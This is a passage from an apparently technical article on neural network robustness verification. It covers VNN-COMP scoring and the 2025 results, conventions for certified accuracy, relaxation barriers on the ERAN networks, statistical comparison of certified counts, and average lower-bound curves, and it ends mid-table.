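If B also gives one wrong answer on the larger benchmark, its points there fall from 500 to 350, and A's 400 becomes the highest total. The benchmark scores change to 100 for A and 87.5 for B, and the final scores are 200 for A and 154.2 for B. B's mistake lowers its own score by 12.5 and raises A's by 20, although A's results stay the same.

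Both effects are large on small benchmarks. In 2025, cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, had 12 instances. CORA solved 11 of them and got the other wrong, which gave it 110 − 150 = −40 points and a benchmark score of 0. SobolBox solved only 6 but made no mistakes, and scored 50. A single correct answer on cersyve was worth 8.3 points of the final score, compared with about 0.09 on safeNLP, a text-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances.

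The scoring rules have also changed. In 2021, the fastest tool on an instance got two extra points and the second fastest got one, as the worked example in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* shows. The 2024 and 2025 editions gave no bonus for speed. This change makes it risky to compare a tool's scores across years, as do changes to the benchmarks.

### Deciding which answer is correct

Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. A counterexample is easy to check, so the rules require a tool that reports one to prove it. When tools disagree, the organisers run the reported input through the network and accept the claim only if the output violates the property. If no tool produces a counterexample, any claimed proof counts as correct. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, criticise this last rule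 because it assumes that the verifiers are sound. Their instances with known answers exposed false verdicts.

Even the check of a counterexample turned out to be less clear-cut than it sounds. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and not on another, because of rounding errors. They published two sets of scores. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property exactly when they rerun it, and the other allows a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. (Troxell and colleagues write that the competition settles such disputes by majority vote, but the published rules don't mention a vote.)

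### The 2025 results

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation, leaving seven tools. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The table covers the regular track, where the highest possible score is 1,600. "Certified" and "refuted" are numbers of instances.

| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Certified, no tolerance | Certified, with tolerance | Refuted |
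|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 | 908 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 | 728 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 | 740 | 317 |

α,β-CROWN won clearly under both rules, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on its general design, bound propagation on GPUs combined with branch and bound. Below first place, the order is less stable from year to year. NeuralSAT came last of eight in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, and second in 2025. CORA rose from seventh to fourth. Marabou, third in 2024, is not among the tools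 ranked in 2025.

Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the tolerance "only swapped the order of #5 and #6" in the ranking, but it completely changed the results on some individual benchmarks. The most striking change was on cifar100, which consists of 200 instances on two large image classifiers. Without the tolerance, NNV came first with 190 certificates, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 100 certificates and 29 counterexamples. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's certificates counted as wrong answers, which cut its points from 1,900 to −1,140 and its benchmark score from 100 to 0.

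The scores without tolerance cannot all be right. NNV's 190 certificates and α,β-CROWN's 29 counterexamples add up to 219, but the benchmark has only 200 instances, so both tools got 10 points for opposite answers on at least 19 of them. The scores with tolerance don't have this contradiction and seem better to cite. NNV's entry also included a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain how it reported certificates for so many images that the other tools could not certify.

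α,β-CROWN gained 33.1 points from the tolerance without solving a single extra instance. Nearly all of the gain came from cifar100, where NNV no longer set the highest total. NeuralSAT lost 84 points on one benchmark, whose instances all contain a hidden counterexample, because 12 of its proofs there became wrong answers.

SobolBox shows why raw counts can mislead. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones with an optimiser, and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes this verdict as "high-confidence but unsound", so none of its 1,122 certificates is a proof. Without the tolerance, it would still have come third by number of certificates, ahead of PyRAT. Allowing the tolerance raised its wrong answers from 55 to 437, with nearly all of the increase on safeNLP.

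### What the score leaves out

The competition records whether a tool solved an instance, not how close it came. For the two-ReLU margin from earlier, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.9 and the triangle relaxation gives −0.15. Both would get 0 points, as would a method that reached −0.001, while any tool that splits the region once would get 10. A tighter relaxation could therefore improve every bound on a benchmark and still not raise the score, unless some of the bounds became positive or the search finished in time.

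The score also combines proofs with counterexamples. This has a large effect on the cora benchmark, which has 180 instances on fully connected classifiers for digits and small photographs. CORA, NNV and nnenum each certified 19 instances there, but their benchmark scores were 93.5, 49.7 and 15.0. The difference comes entirely from counterexamples. CORA found 124, NNV 57 and nnenum 4. The number of certified instances is more relevant to the quality of lower bounds, and by that count the winner, α,β-CROWN, was only three instances ahead of these tools.

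The table below gives both numbers for four image benchmarks, using the results with tolerance. Each cell shows certified and then refuted instances.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 200 | 100 / 29 | 87 / 25 (4 wrong) | 61 / 25 | 0 / 10 |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 137 / 38 | 116 / 37 (1 wrong) | 68 / 35 | 0 / 5 |
| cora | 180 | 22 / 131 | 21 / 131 | 20 / 128 | 19 / 124 |
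| vit (extended track) | 200 | 125 / 0 | 67 / 0 | 83 / 0 | not listed |

None of these shares is a certified accuracy, because the benchmarks' proposers filtered the test images. For cifar100 and tinyimagenet, they drew images at random and removed those that plain CROWN could already certify. For vit, which tests small vision transformers (networks built on the attention mechanism of language models), they also removed images for which a strong PGD attack found an adversarial example, which is why nobody refuted any vit instance. Filtering saves time and makes the benchmark harder, but the 125 certificates out of 200 on vit do not mean that 62.5% of ordinary test images are provably robust. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how many images each filter removed.

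The leader, α,β-CROWN, solved every instance on 12 of the 16 regular benchmarks, so it has no room to improve on those. NeuralSAT also solved every instance on seven of the 12, so the gap between the two tools comes from the other nine regular benchmarks. On two benchmarks in the extended track, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a listed result, so its score of 100 there does not reflect a comparison with other tools.

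NeuralSAT's developers proposed ReluSplitter as a partial remedy. It takes an instance from an earlier benchmark and rewrites the network into one that computes the same function but has more unstable ReLUs. The true margin is unchanged, but it is harder to bound, so the same property is harder to prove. On the original and rewritten instances combined, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7%, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%.

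### How much the ranking depends on the benchmark

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on two benchmarks from earlier competitions. The mnist_fc benchmark has 90 instances on fully connected digit classifiers, and oval21 has 30 on convolutional networks. All the tools ran on the same 32-core processor without a GPU, with a limit of 360 seconds per instance. The last column shows scores calculated from the solved counts with the competition's formula, assuming no tool gave a wrong answer.

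| Verifier | Solved on mnist_fc (of 90) | Solved on oval21 (of 30) | Total solved | Competition-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 38 | 20 | 58 | 180.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 35 | 18 | 53 | 164.5 |
| α,β-CROWN | 41 | 15 | 56 | 162.2 |
| PyRAT | 47 | 8 | 55 | 140.0 |
| nnenum | 37 | 3 | 40 | 93.7 |

PyRAT is the best of the five on mnist_fc but solves only 8 of the 30 instances on oval21. NeuralSAT is last on mnist_fc and second on oval21. A paper that used only one of these benchmarks could accurately rank either tool above the other, depending on which benchmark it used. The ranking also depends on how the results are combined. PyRAT solves two more instances than NeuralSAT in total but scores 24.5 points less, because each instance on the smaller benchmark carries more weight.

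These results do not show that Marabou is better than α,β-CROWN in general. The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT teams both chose a GPU machine for the 2025 competition, but their tools ran without one here. The Marabou team chose the machine without a GPU in 2024. Running every tool on one processor makes the hardware identical, but it handicaps those whose main advantage is parallel work on a GPU. The table is still useful to someone who has no GPU.

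The same study offers some clues about why the benchmarks are hard in different ways. One of its measures compares the bound from interval arithmetic with the smallest margin found by sampling:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{smallest sampled margin} - \text{interval bound}}{|\text{smallest sampled margin}|}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. For the two-ReLU margin, the ratio is (0.1 + 0.9)/0.1 = 10. On the last 16 instances of mnist_fc, it is at least 200,000, so interval arithmetic gives a verifier practically no information there.

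Another measure estimates how many pixels the margin's sensitivity is spread over. It takes the gradient $g$ of the margin at many sampled points and averages $(\sum_i |g_i|)^2 / \sum_i g_i^2$. The result is $r$ if $r$ pixels have equal influence and the rest have none. Seven of the oval21 instances have values above 1,000, more than twice the highest value on mnist_fc, and at most two of the five verifiers certified each of these seven. This makes it plausible that different methods suit the two benchmarks, although the measures do not explain why PyRAT does well on one and badly on the other.

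### Measuring what each verifier adds

A ranking by totals also doesn't show whether two tools solve the same instances. Researchers who tested CPU and GPU verifiers on 79 networks, from a user's point of view rather than a competitor's, found that no single algorithm was best on every instance. They found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and another tool, PeregriNN, were both competitive on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. A user with enough computing time may therefore solve more instances by running several verifiers than by running only the winner.

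Their study credits each verifier in two ways. The marginal contribution is the number of instances that the whole group would lose if that verifier dropped out. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, imagines the verifiers joining the group one at a time and averages the number of newly solved instances over all possible orders. When the aim is simply to solve as many instances as possible, every order gives the credit for an instance to the first verifier in line that can solve it. On average, the verifiers that solve it therefore share it equally:

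$$\text{Shapley value of } v = \sum_{i \text{ solved by } v} \frac{1}{k_i}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of verifiers that solve instance $i$.

Suppose verifiers A and B both solve the same six instances and C solves only two others. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0, because either can replace the other, and C has 2. The Shapley values of A, B and C are 3, 3 and 2. The marginal contribution is useful for deciding which tool to add to a collection or remove from it, but on its own it would make A and B look worthless. The Shapley value avoids this.

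Both measures assume that the answers are correct, and a false certificate can look like a valuable contribution because no other tool confirms it. This matters in the 2026 competition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced procedures similar to those of previous editions, with the results to be presented in Lisbon in July. The instance results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include at least twelve on the vit benchmark that only one tool solved, in 1.2 to 1.5 seconds each. Where other tools also solved neighbouring instances, they took between 5 and 68 seconds.

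This could be a real advance in verifying transformers, but the benchmark is a poor test of that because its proposers removed the images with known adversarial examples. Kaulen and colleagues warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Confirming the twelve certificates would take a second sound verifier that can solve the same instances, or a written proof that an independent program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

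## Counting certified images

The certified count is the number of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the region. An image counts only if the lower bound is positive against every wrong class, so an image with positive bounds against only eight of nine wrong classes is not counted. Certified accuracy is this count divided by a number of images, but papers differ on which number they use.

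### Which images go in the denominator

Many papers divide the number of certified images by the number of all images in the sample, including those the network misclassifies even when unaltered. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines the robustness of a network over a dataset this way. Other papers leave the misclassified images out. Bosman, Berger and colleagues mention both conventions in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* and use the second.

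The percentage of images certified can be taken over all test images or only the correctly classified ones. The two figures are close on an accurate network but can differ a lot on an inaccurate one. LPD-MLP-B at ε = 0.4, one of the networks that Salman and colleagues trained for provability, misclassifies 68% of unaltered digits. The best triangle relaxation certifies 16.4% of all test images on it, which is 51.1% of the correctly classified ones.

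A third denominator leaves out even more images. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change a limited number of pixels. It skips every image that already has a known adversarial example of the target size or smaller. On a network with 512 neurons and 100 correctly classified images, 46 candidates remain when the attacker may change six pixels. FocusBranch certifies 29 of them, and a variant of an earlier verifier, CoVerD, certifies 13. The results table gives FocusBranch's result both as a count, 29, and as a share of the candidates, 63.0%. The percentage is a fair measure of the verifier's success on the candidates, but it is more than twice the certified accuracy.

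Any of these denominators works for ranking verifiers on one network and one set of images, because it is the same for every verifier. Percentages from different papers may not be comparable, because the papers may use different denominators. It is safest to publish the raw count with the number of images tested, the number classified correctly and the number for which an attack found an adversarial example.

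### Timeouts and the attack ceiling

A verifier that runs out of time on an image has proved nothing about it, so the image counts as uncertified. Leaving timeouts out of the denominator would reward verifiers for giving up. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, report separate numbers of certified, refuted and timed-out images, which makes the effect easy to see. They ran four complete verifiers, including their own LayerABS, on 100 correctly classified digits with a 6x100 network at ε = 0.019 and a limit of 2,000 seconds. (The usual radius for ERAN's 6x100 is 0.026, so these counts are not comparable with the ones further down.)

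| Verifier | Certified | Refuted | Timed out | Certified share of decided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerABS | 82 | 1 | 17 | 98.8% |
| MIPVerify | 65 | 1 | 34 | 98.5% |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound (GPU) | 51 | 0 | 49 | 100% |
| Marabou | 38 | 4 | 58 | 90.5% |

By the last column β-CROWN would win, although it left almost half the images undecided.

Counting timeouts as failures makes the count depend on the time limit, and sometimes on settings unrelated to completeness. An incomplete version of LayerABS certified 84 images on the same network, two more than the complete version. On a 9x200 network, the incomplete version certified 86 images and the complete version 75. The incomplete version drops the final, exact stage, but in the stage before it, it encodes the last three layers exactly, while the complete version encodes two.

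The attack ceiling is the earlier PGD limit expressed as a number of images. The number of truly robust images lies between the certified count and this ceiling. *Cascading Robustness Verification* treats narrowing this interval as the purpose of verification.

The ceiling can be too high because an attack can miss adversarial examples. On LPD-MLP-B at ε = 0.2, an exact solver finished on every image and showed that 63.7% of the test images are robust, whereas PGD gave a ceiling of 66.2%. The 2.5-point difference comes from images with adversarial examples that PGD did not find. A verifier that certifies fewer images than the ceiling may therefore have already certified every robust image.

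### How much an exact relaxation gains

The attack ceiling was central to the 2019 experiment behind the convex relaxation barrier. Salman and colleagues wanted to know whether the fast verifiers of the time certified so little because they solved the triangle relaxation badly, or because the relaxation itself was too loose. They compared three methods:

- LP-GREEDY, the fast dual method of Wong and Kolter, sets its variables by a rule instead of optimising them.
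- LP-LAST takes its intermediate bounds from LP-GREEDY but solves the final linear program exactly.
- LP-ALL also solves linear programs for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron, layer by layer. No method that relaxes each ReLU as a function of its one input can beat it.

LP-ALL is the main reason why the study needed its 22 CPU-years, which the team spread over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

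In one part of the study, Salman and colleagues reported robust error on the MNIST test set for the two fully connected designs, MLP-A and MLP-B. Robust error is the share of images for which the network misclassifies at least one point in the region. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and 100% minus the certified accuracy gives an upper bound. They also ran a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is exact because it gives every unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. They limited the MILP to an hour per problem, and the table shows the remaining range for the robust error.

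| Network | ε | PGD (lower bound) | LP-GREEDY (upper bound) | LP-ALL (upper bound) | MILP (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 4.17% | 13.40% | 10.04% | 4.18–5.78% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.05 | 6.06% | 33.09% | 23.29% | 6.11–11.38% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86% | 71.34% | 61.59% | 16.25–34.37% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 11.51% | 67.50% | 60.14% | 14.36–30.81% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 10.06% | 35.11% | 26.41% | 10.16–13.48% |
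| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 20.37% | 75.85% | 65.70% | 20.43–48.67% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 53.37% | 99.39% | 97.95% | 53.37–94.04% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39% | 18.32% | 17.24% | 14.45% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.2 | 33.85% | 41.67% | 37.50% | 36.33% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 57.29% | 66.85% | 60.17% | 59.85% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.4 | 81.85% | 87.89% | 83.62% | 83.17% |

On the seven combinations of network and radius without training for provability, going from LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL closed between 3% and 36% of the gap to PGD. At ε = 0.02 on the normally trained network, closing about a third of the gap certified an additional 8.7% of the test images. But most of the gap remained even with an exact solution to the relaxation, so faster solvers for the same relaxation could not close it.

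The MILP column shows that much of the remaining error bound comes from the relaxation, not the network. On ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL gives an upper bound of 61.59% on the error, while MILP lowers it to 34.37%. So at least 27% of the test images are robust, but even the best triangle relaxation cannot certify them. On the LPD networks, LP-ALL comes within three percentage points of the exact error because their training had already made the relaxation tight.

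The factor of 1.5 to 5 between attacks and certificates comes from another part of the study and compares radii, not counts. If PGD first succeeds at ε = 0.1, a factor of 5 means the verifier certifies robustness only up to ε = 0.02. On MNIST, the factor was between 1.5 and 5 for networks with ordinary or adversarial training and below 1.5 for LPD networks. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all three types. Each value is a median over only ten images. PGD may also account for part of the gap, since the nearest adversarial example may be closer than the one it found.

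### Past the barrier on the ERAN networks

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their tighter relaxation a year later on seven ERAN networks, using the first 1,000 test images minus the misclassified ones. They built two verifiers from it. FastC2V starts from a DeepPoly bound, finds the point in the relaxation that attains it, and checks each neuron's upper line there. If one of the new inequalities cuts off that point, FastC2V replaces the line with that inequality and recomputes the bound. The tested version does this once. OptC2V starts from the triangle linear program and, in each of three rounds, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron.

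The ceiling comes from running 20 steps of gradient descent from each of 100 random starting points per image (10 for two of the convolutional networks). The table adds two methods from 2021, using results that Wang and colleagues published for the same networks, radii and 1,000 images. The figures for kPoly, a multi-neuron relaxation from 2019, come from an earlier paper.

| Network | DeepPoly | Triangle LP | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Ceiling in 2020 / 2021 |
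|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 510 | 699 | 842 / 842 |
| MNIST 9x100 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 428 | 620 | 820 / 820 |
| MNIST 6x200 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 690 | 774 | 901 / 901 |
| MNIST 9x200 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 624 | 735 | 911 / 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 | 242 | 274 | 436 | 347 | 598 | 727 | 746 / 732 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 775 | 793 | 831 / 804 |
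| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 446 | 463 | 482 / 481 |

The "Triangle LP" column gives the barrier, since this method solves a linear program for every neuron, as LP-ALL does. FastC2V certifies more images than Triangle LP on six of the seven networks without solving any linear programs. It is also faster, averaging 8.7 seconds per image on 6x100 compared with 50.5 for Triangle LP. On that network, OptC2V averages 136.7 seconds and certifies more than twice as many images as Triangle LP. OptC2V certifies more images than kPoly on five networks, 12 fewer on 6x100 and one fewer on CIFAR-10.

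On 6x100, neither OptC2V nor kPoly certified much more than half the upper bound. On the fully connected networks, PRIMA certified between 44 and 96 more images than the better of the two, and β-CROWN added far more. On the MNIST ConvSmall, β-CROWN certified only five fewer images than the upper bound, so that network is no longer useful for comparing strong verifiers at the usual radius.

Wang and colleagues obtained the 699 certificates on 6x100 after spending 80% of the time budget on computing some intermediate bounds with integer programs before branch and bound began, as they did for the other three fully connected networks. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, showed how much the count depends on this step. Without it, on the first 100 images and at the same radius, α,β-CROWN certified 33 images in 10 seconds each, 35 in 30 seconds and 40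 in 2,000 seconds, the last of which left 50 undecided. With the step, only 13 were undecided. Since at most 90 images could be certified, that means 77 certificates.

Their own verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for ten seconds and then uses many small integer programs on the remaining images. Each program encodes only the few ReLUs that matter most for one neuron's bounds and relaxes the rest. Hybrid MILP also left 13 images undecided on 6x100, in half the time, and on 9x200 it left 8 undecided against 16. Verifiers can now settle most images on these networks, but they still differ on the last tenth or so.

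### What a count hides

OptC2V's 429 images and kPoly's 441 look like nearly the same result, but the totals don't show whether they are the same images. If both verifiers are sound, all their certificates lie among the 842 images that the attack failed to break. The two sets must then share at least

$$429 + 441 - 842 = 28$$

images, and they can share at most 429. At one extreme, running both verifiers would certify all 842 images. At the other, OptC2V would add nothing to kPoly.

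The two methods probably certify many of the same images. Both are tighter than DeepPoly, so they presumably both certify most of the 160 images it certifies, and images with a wide margin tend to be easy for every verifier. But only per-image results can show the actual overlap, and a list of them takes very little space to publish.

The list is also needed to judge whether a difference between two counts could be chance. On a fixed set of images, a deterministic verifier's count has no sampling error. Readers usually want to know about images in general, though, and for that purpose the test images are a sample. If a verifier certifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn images, the standard error of that share is

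$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a share near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 images, so a 95% interval extends roughly 7 points to either side. The standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 5 points with 100. On 6x100, for example, the ceiling is 90% for the first 100 images and 84.2% for the first 1,000. This 5.8-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors for a sample of 100 with a share near 84%.

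Two verifiers on the same 200 images are easier to compare than these intervals suggest, because an image that both certify, or that neither does, says nothing about which is better. Suppose verifier A certifies 12 images that B does not, and B certifies 4 that A does not. If neither were better in general, each of these 16 images would be equally likely to fall to A or to B, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is

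$$\frac{1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1}{2^{16}} \approx 0.038$$

and doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in B's favour, gives p ≈ 0.077. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. By the usual threshold of 0.05, A's lead of eight images could still be luck.

Treating the two counts as independent samples would greatly overstate the uncertainty, giving the 4-point difference a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 2 in the paired calculation. A normal approximation to the paired test would give p = 0.046, just under the threshold, so the exact test is worth using with this few disputed images. The same lead would be far stronger evidence if A certified eight images that B missed and B certified none that A missed, since p would then be 0.008. Readers can't distinguish these cases when a paper reports only "108 against 100".

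OptC2V only adds valid inequalities to the triangle linear program, so with exact arithmetic it certifies every image that the triangle does, on any network. The size of the gain is therefore more useful than a p-value for "no difference". On 6x100, the triangle's 201 images should all be among OptC2V's 429, a gain of 22.8 points with a 95% interval of about 20 to 25. If the per-image list did show an image that only the triangle certified, the likely causes would be rounding, a time limit or different intermediate bounds.

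Testing more images makes the result for one set of trained weights more precise, but it cannot show whether the result would hold after the network is retrained.

### Counting at every radius

A count is taken at one radius, and as the choice of radius can decide a comparison, it is natural to look at all of them. For each image $i$, let $r_i$ be its certified radius, the largest radius at which the verifier certifies it, with $r_i = 0$ if the network misclassifies the image. Suppose also that certification is monotone: a verifier that certifies an image at one radius certifies it at every smaller one. The certified share at radius ε, written $C(\varepsilon)$, is then the share of images with $r_i \ge \varepsilon$. An image contributes $1/n$ to this share from 0 up to $r_i$ and nothing beyond, so

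$$\int_0^\infty C(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

The area under the curve is the mean certified radius, and the area between two verifiers' curves is the difference between their means.

Real verifiers are not always monotone. A rule that switches slopes as the bounds change, or a search that runs out of time, can fail at one radius and succeed at a larger one. A proof for a large region also covers every smaller region inside it, so an image with a certificate at ε = 0.03 counts as certified at 0.02, even if the verifier failed there. A binary search for $r_i$ may still stop too early on such an image, which understates the radius but does not produce a false certificate.

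*DualApp* (2022) uses the largest certified radius to measure the precision of verifiers and calls it the "certified lower bound". This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, not on the margin.

A few images with large radii can dominate the mean. Suppose verifier A certifies radii of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10 on three images, and verifier B certifies 0.03 on each. A has the higher mean, 0.04 against 0.03, but at ε = 0.02 B certifies all three images and A certifies only one. The full curve of certified counts against ε shows this difference.

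Bosman and colleagues studied such curves for networks instead of verifiers. Their critical ε is the largest radius at which the network is truly robust, so they used a complete verifier, based on branch and bound, with a one-hour limit per query. They tested 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, searching a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399. When queries timed out, which affected 2.6% of cases, they cautiously used the largest radius with a proof.

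Plain binary search needed 12.7 queries per image on average and 2.8 hours of processor time. The team sped it up by testing several radii at once. If the network is robust at the larger of two radii, the query for the smaller one can stop. Running two queries in parallel cut the waiting time by about a third but used a quarter more processor time.

Which of the two networks ranks as more robust depends on the radius tested. At ε = 0.012, a radius common in other work, the network called net was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04, net was robust on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

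For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. With mean μ and standard deviation σ for the logarithms, and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the robust share at radius ε would be

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \varepsilon - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

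Two numbers would then describe a network at every radius. Under this formula, two curves with different values of σ always cross exactly once, though possibly at a radius where both shares are close to 0% or 100%.

The evidence for the log-normal shape is modest because the test can miss moderate departures from it with at most 100 images per network. Other researchers had earlier found roughly normal distributions for some networks, using an incomplete verifier. Most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues examined did not fit the log-normal shape, and timeouts left many radii poorly determined on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. Extrapolating a certified share from one radius to another is therefore risky on the networks that are hardest to verify.

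## Computing an average lower bound

A certified count changes only when a verifier's bound changes sign, so it doesn't show how close the verifier came to a proof. At a large radius, two quite different verifiers can both certify nothing. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) ran two fast verifiers, CROWN-Ada (CROWN with its slope rule) and Fast-Lip, on 1,000 correctly classified digits at ρ = 0.7. PGD found no adversarial example for 485 of the digits, but neither verifier certified any.

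An average of the bounds can still separate two such verifiers, because it registers progress on inputs that neither can certify yet.

### The procedure

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a network and take the first $N$ test images that it classifies correctly.
2. Pair each image with every wrong class. With ten classes, $N$ images give $9N$ class pairs.
3. Choose a range of radii, from near zero to a little past the point where the average attack bound turns negative.
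4. At each radius, run every verifier on every class pair and record its lower bound, including negative ones.
5. Run PGD on the same class pairs and record the smallest margin it finds for each.
6. At each radius, average each verifier's bounds and the attack bounds, and plot the averages against the radius.

Write $L_V(i, j, \varepsilon)$ for the lower bound that verifier $V$ computes for image $i$ against wrong class $j$ at radius ε, and $K$ for the number of classes. The average lower bound is

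$$\bar L_V(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq y_i} L_V(i, j, \varepsilon)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $i$. The same formula with PGD's margins gives the average attack bound $\bar U(\varepsilon)$. For a Euclidean radius, ρ replaces ε. Since each true minimum lies between its two bounds, so does the average true minimum $\bar m$:

$$\bar L_V(\varepsilon) \le \bar m(\varepsilon) \le \bar U(\varepsilon)$$

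We can compare two verifiers without knowing $\bar m$, which nobody knows for a large network. A verifier's average looseness is $\bar m - \bar L_V$, so $\bar m$ cancels when we subtract one verifier's looseness from the other's. The difference between their average lower bounds is therefore exactly the difference in their average looseness.

The gap between the attack curve and a verifier's curve is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from a weak attack. For example, the margin worked out by hand earlier, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1, is flat for positive $x$. If PGD starts at $x = 0.5$, the gradient is zero, so it stays there and returns 0.6, although the true minimum over $|x| \le 1$ is 0.1. Running PGD from several random starting points makes this less likely.

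The same margin can serve for a small worked average. Let it be the margin against one wrong class, and let the margin against a second wrong class be 0.4 higher everywhere. Averaging over these two class pairs gives:

| ε | Interval arithmetic | Triangle relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

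All the curves start at the same value because at radius zero the region contains only the unaltered image, so there is nothing to relax. This value is positive because the procedure uses only correctly classified images. The curves separate as the radius grows.

### All wrong classes, or only the worst

At ε = 1, the triangle relaxation's lower bounds for the two class pairs are −0.15 and 0.25. Their average, 0.05, is positive, but the relaxation doesn't certify the image because one of the bounds is negative. With ten classes, the average for an uncertified image can be much higher. If a verifier gets a bound of 5 against eight wrong classes and −1 against the ninth, the average is 39/9 ≈ 4.33.

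The alternative is to take the lowest bound for each image first and then average over images:

$$\bar L_V^{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j \neq y_i} L_V(i, j, \varepsilon)$$

The image in the example now contributes −1. This version follows the definition of robustness, which depends on the smallest margin over all wrong classes. It never exceeds the average over all classes.

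Averaging over all the classes can still be useful. Each class pair is a separate minimisation, and someone studying a relaxation may want to know how well it does on all of them, not only on the one that decides the certificate. Most wrong classes are easy to rule out, though. A digit classifier may have no trouble telling a 1 from an 8, and a tighter bound on that pair raises the average without helping to certify anything. The worst-class average seems better for judging verifiers by what they can prove. Both averages come from the same recorded bounds, so a paper can report both without rerunning anything.

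Papers do not always make clear which version they use. Chiu and Zhang define the "robustness margin" of an image as the minimum over all wrong classes. They use the same term in the captions of their curves, which they describe as showing lower bounds on the robustness margin, but the curves average over all nine wrong classes.

Dathathri and colleagues plotted the verifier's worst-class bound against the attack's for each of 100 random images, without averaging. If the verifier were perfectly tight and the attack perfect, every point would lie on the diagonal. SDP-FO's points lay close to it, while those for the LP relaxation and CROWN were much further away, and many of CROWN's fell outside the plotted range. Unlike an average, this kind of plot shows whether a verifier is slightly loose on every image or very loose on a few. However, it covers only one radius, so it doesn't replace the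 curves.

Using all the classes also makes the sample look larger than it is. Ten images give 90 class pairs, but the nine bounds from one image tend to rise and fall together. If $r$ is the correlation between two bounds from the same image, the 90 bounds are worth about

$$\frac{90}{1 + 8r}$$

independent ones. For $r = 0.5$ that is 18, and for $r = 1$ it is only ten. A simple remedy is to average the nine differences between two verifiers within each image and calculate a standard error from the ten results.

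### The curves in three papers

Three related papers use this procedure, all for Euclidean radii in their main experiments. They share two authors, Hong-Ming Chiu and Richard Zhang.

| Method introduced | Class pairs | Verifiers in the curves | Tested in the paper but not in the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
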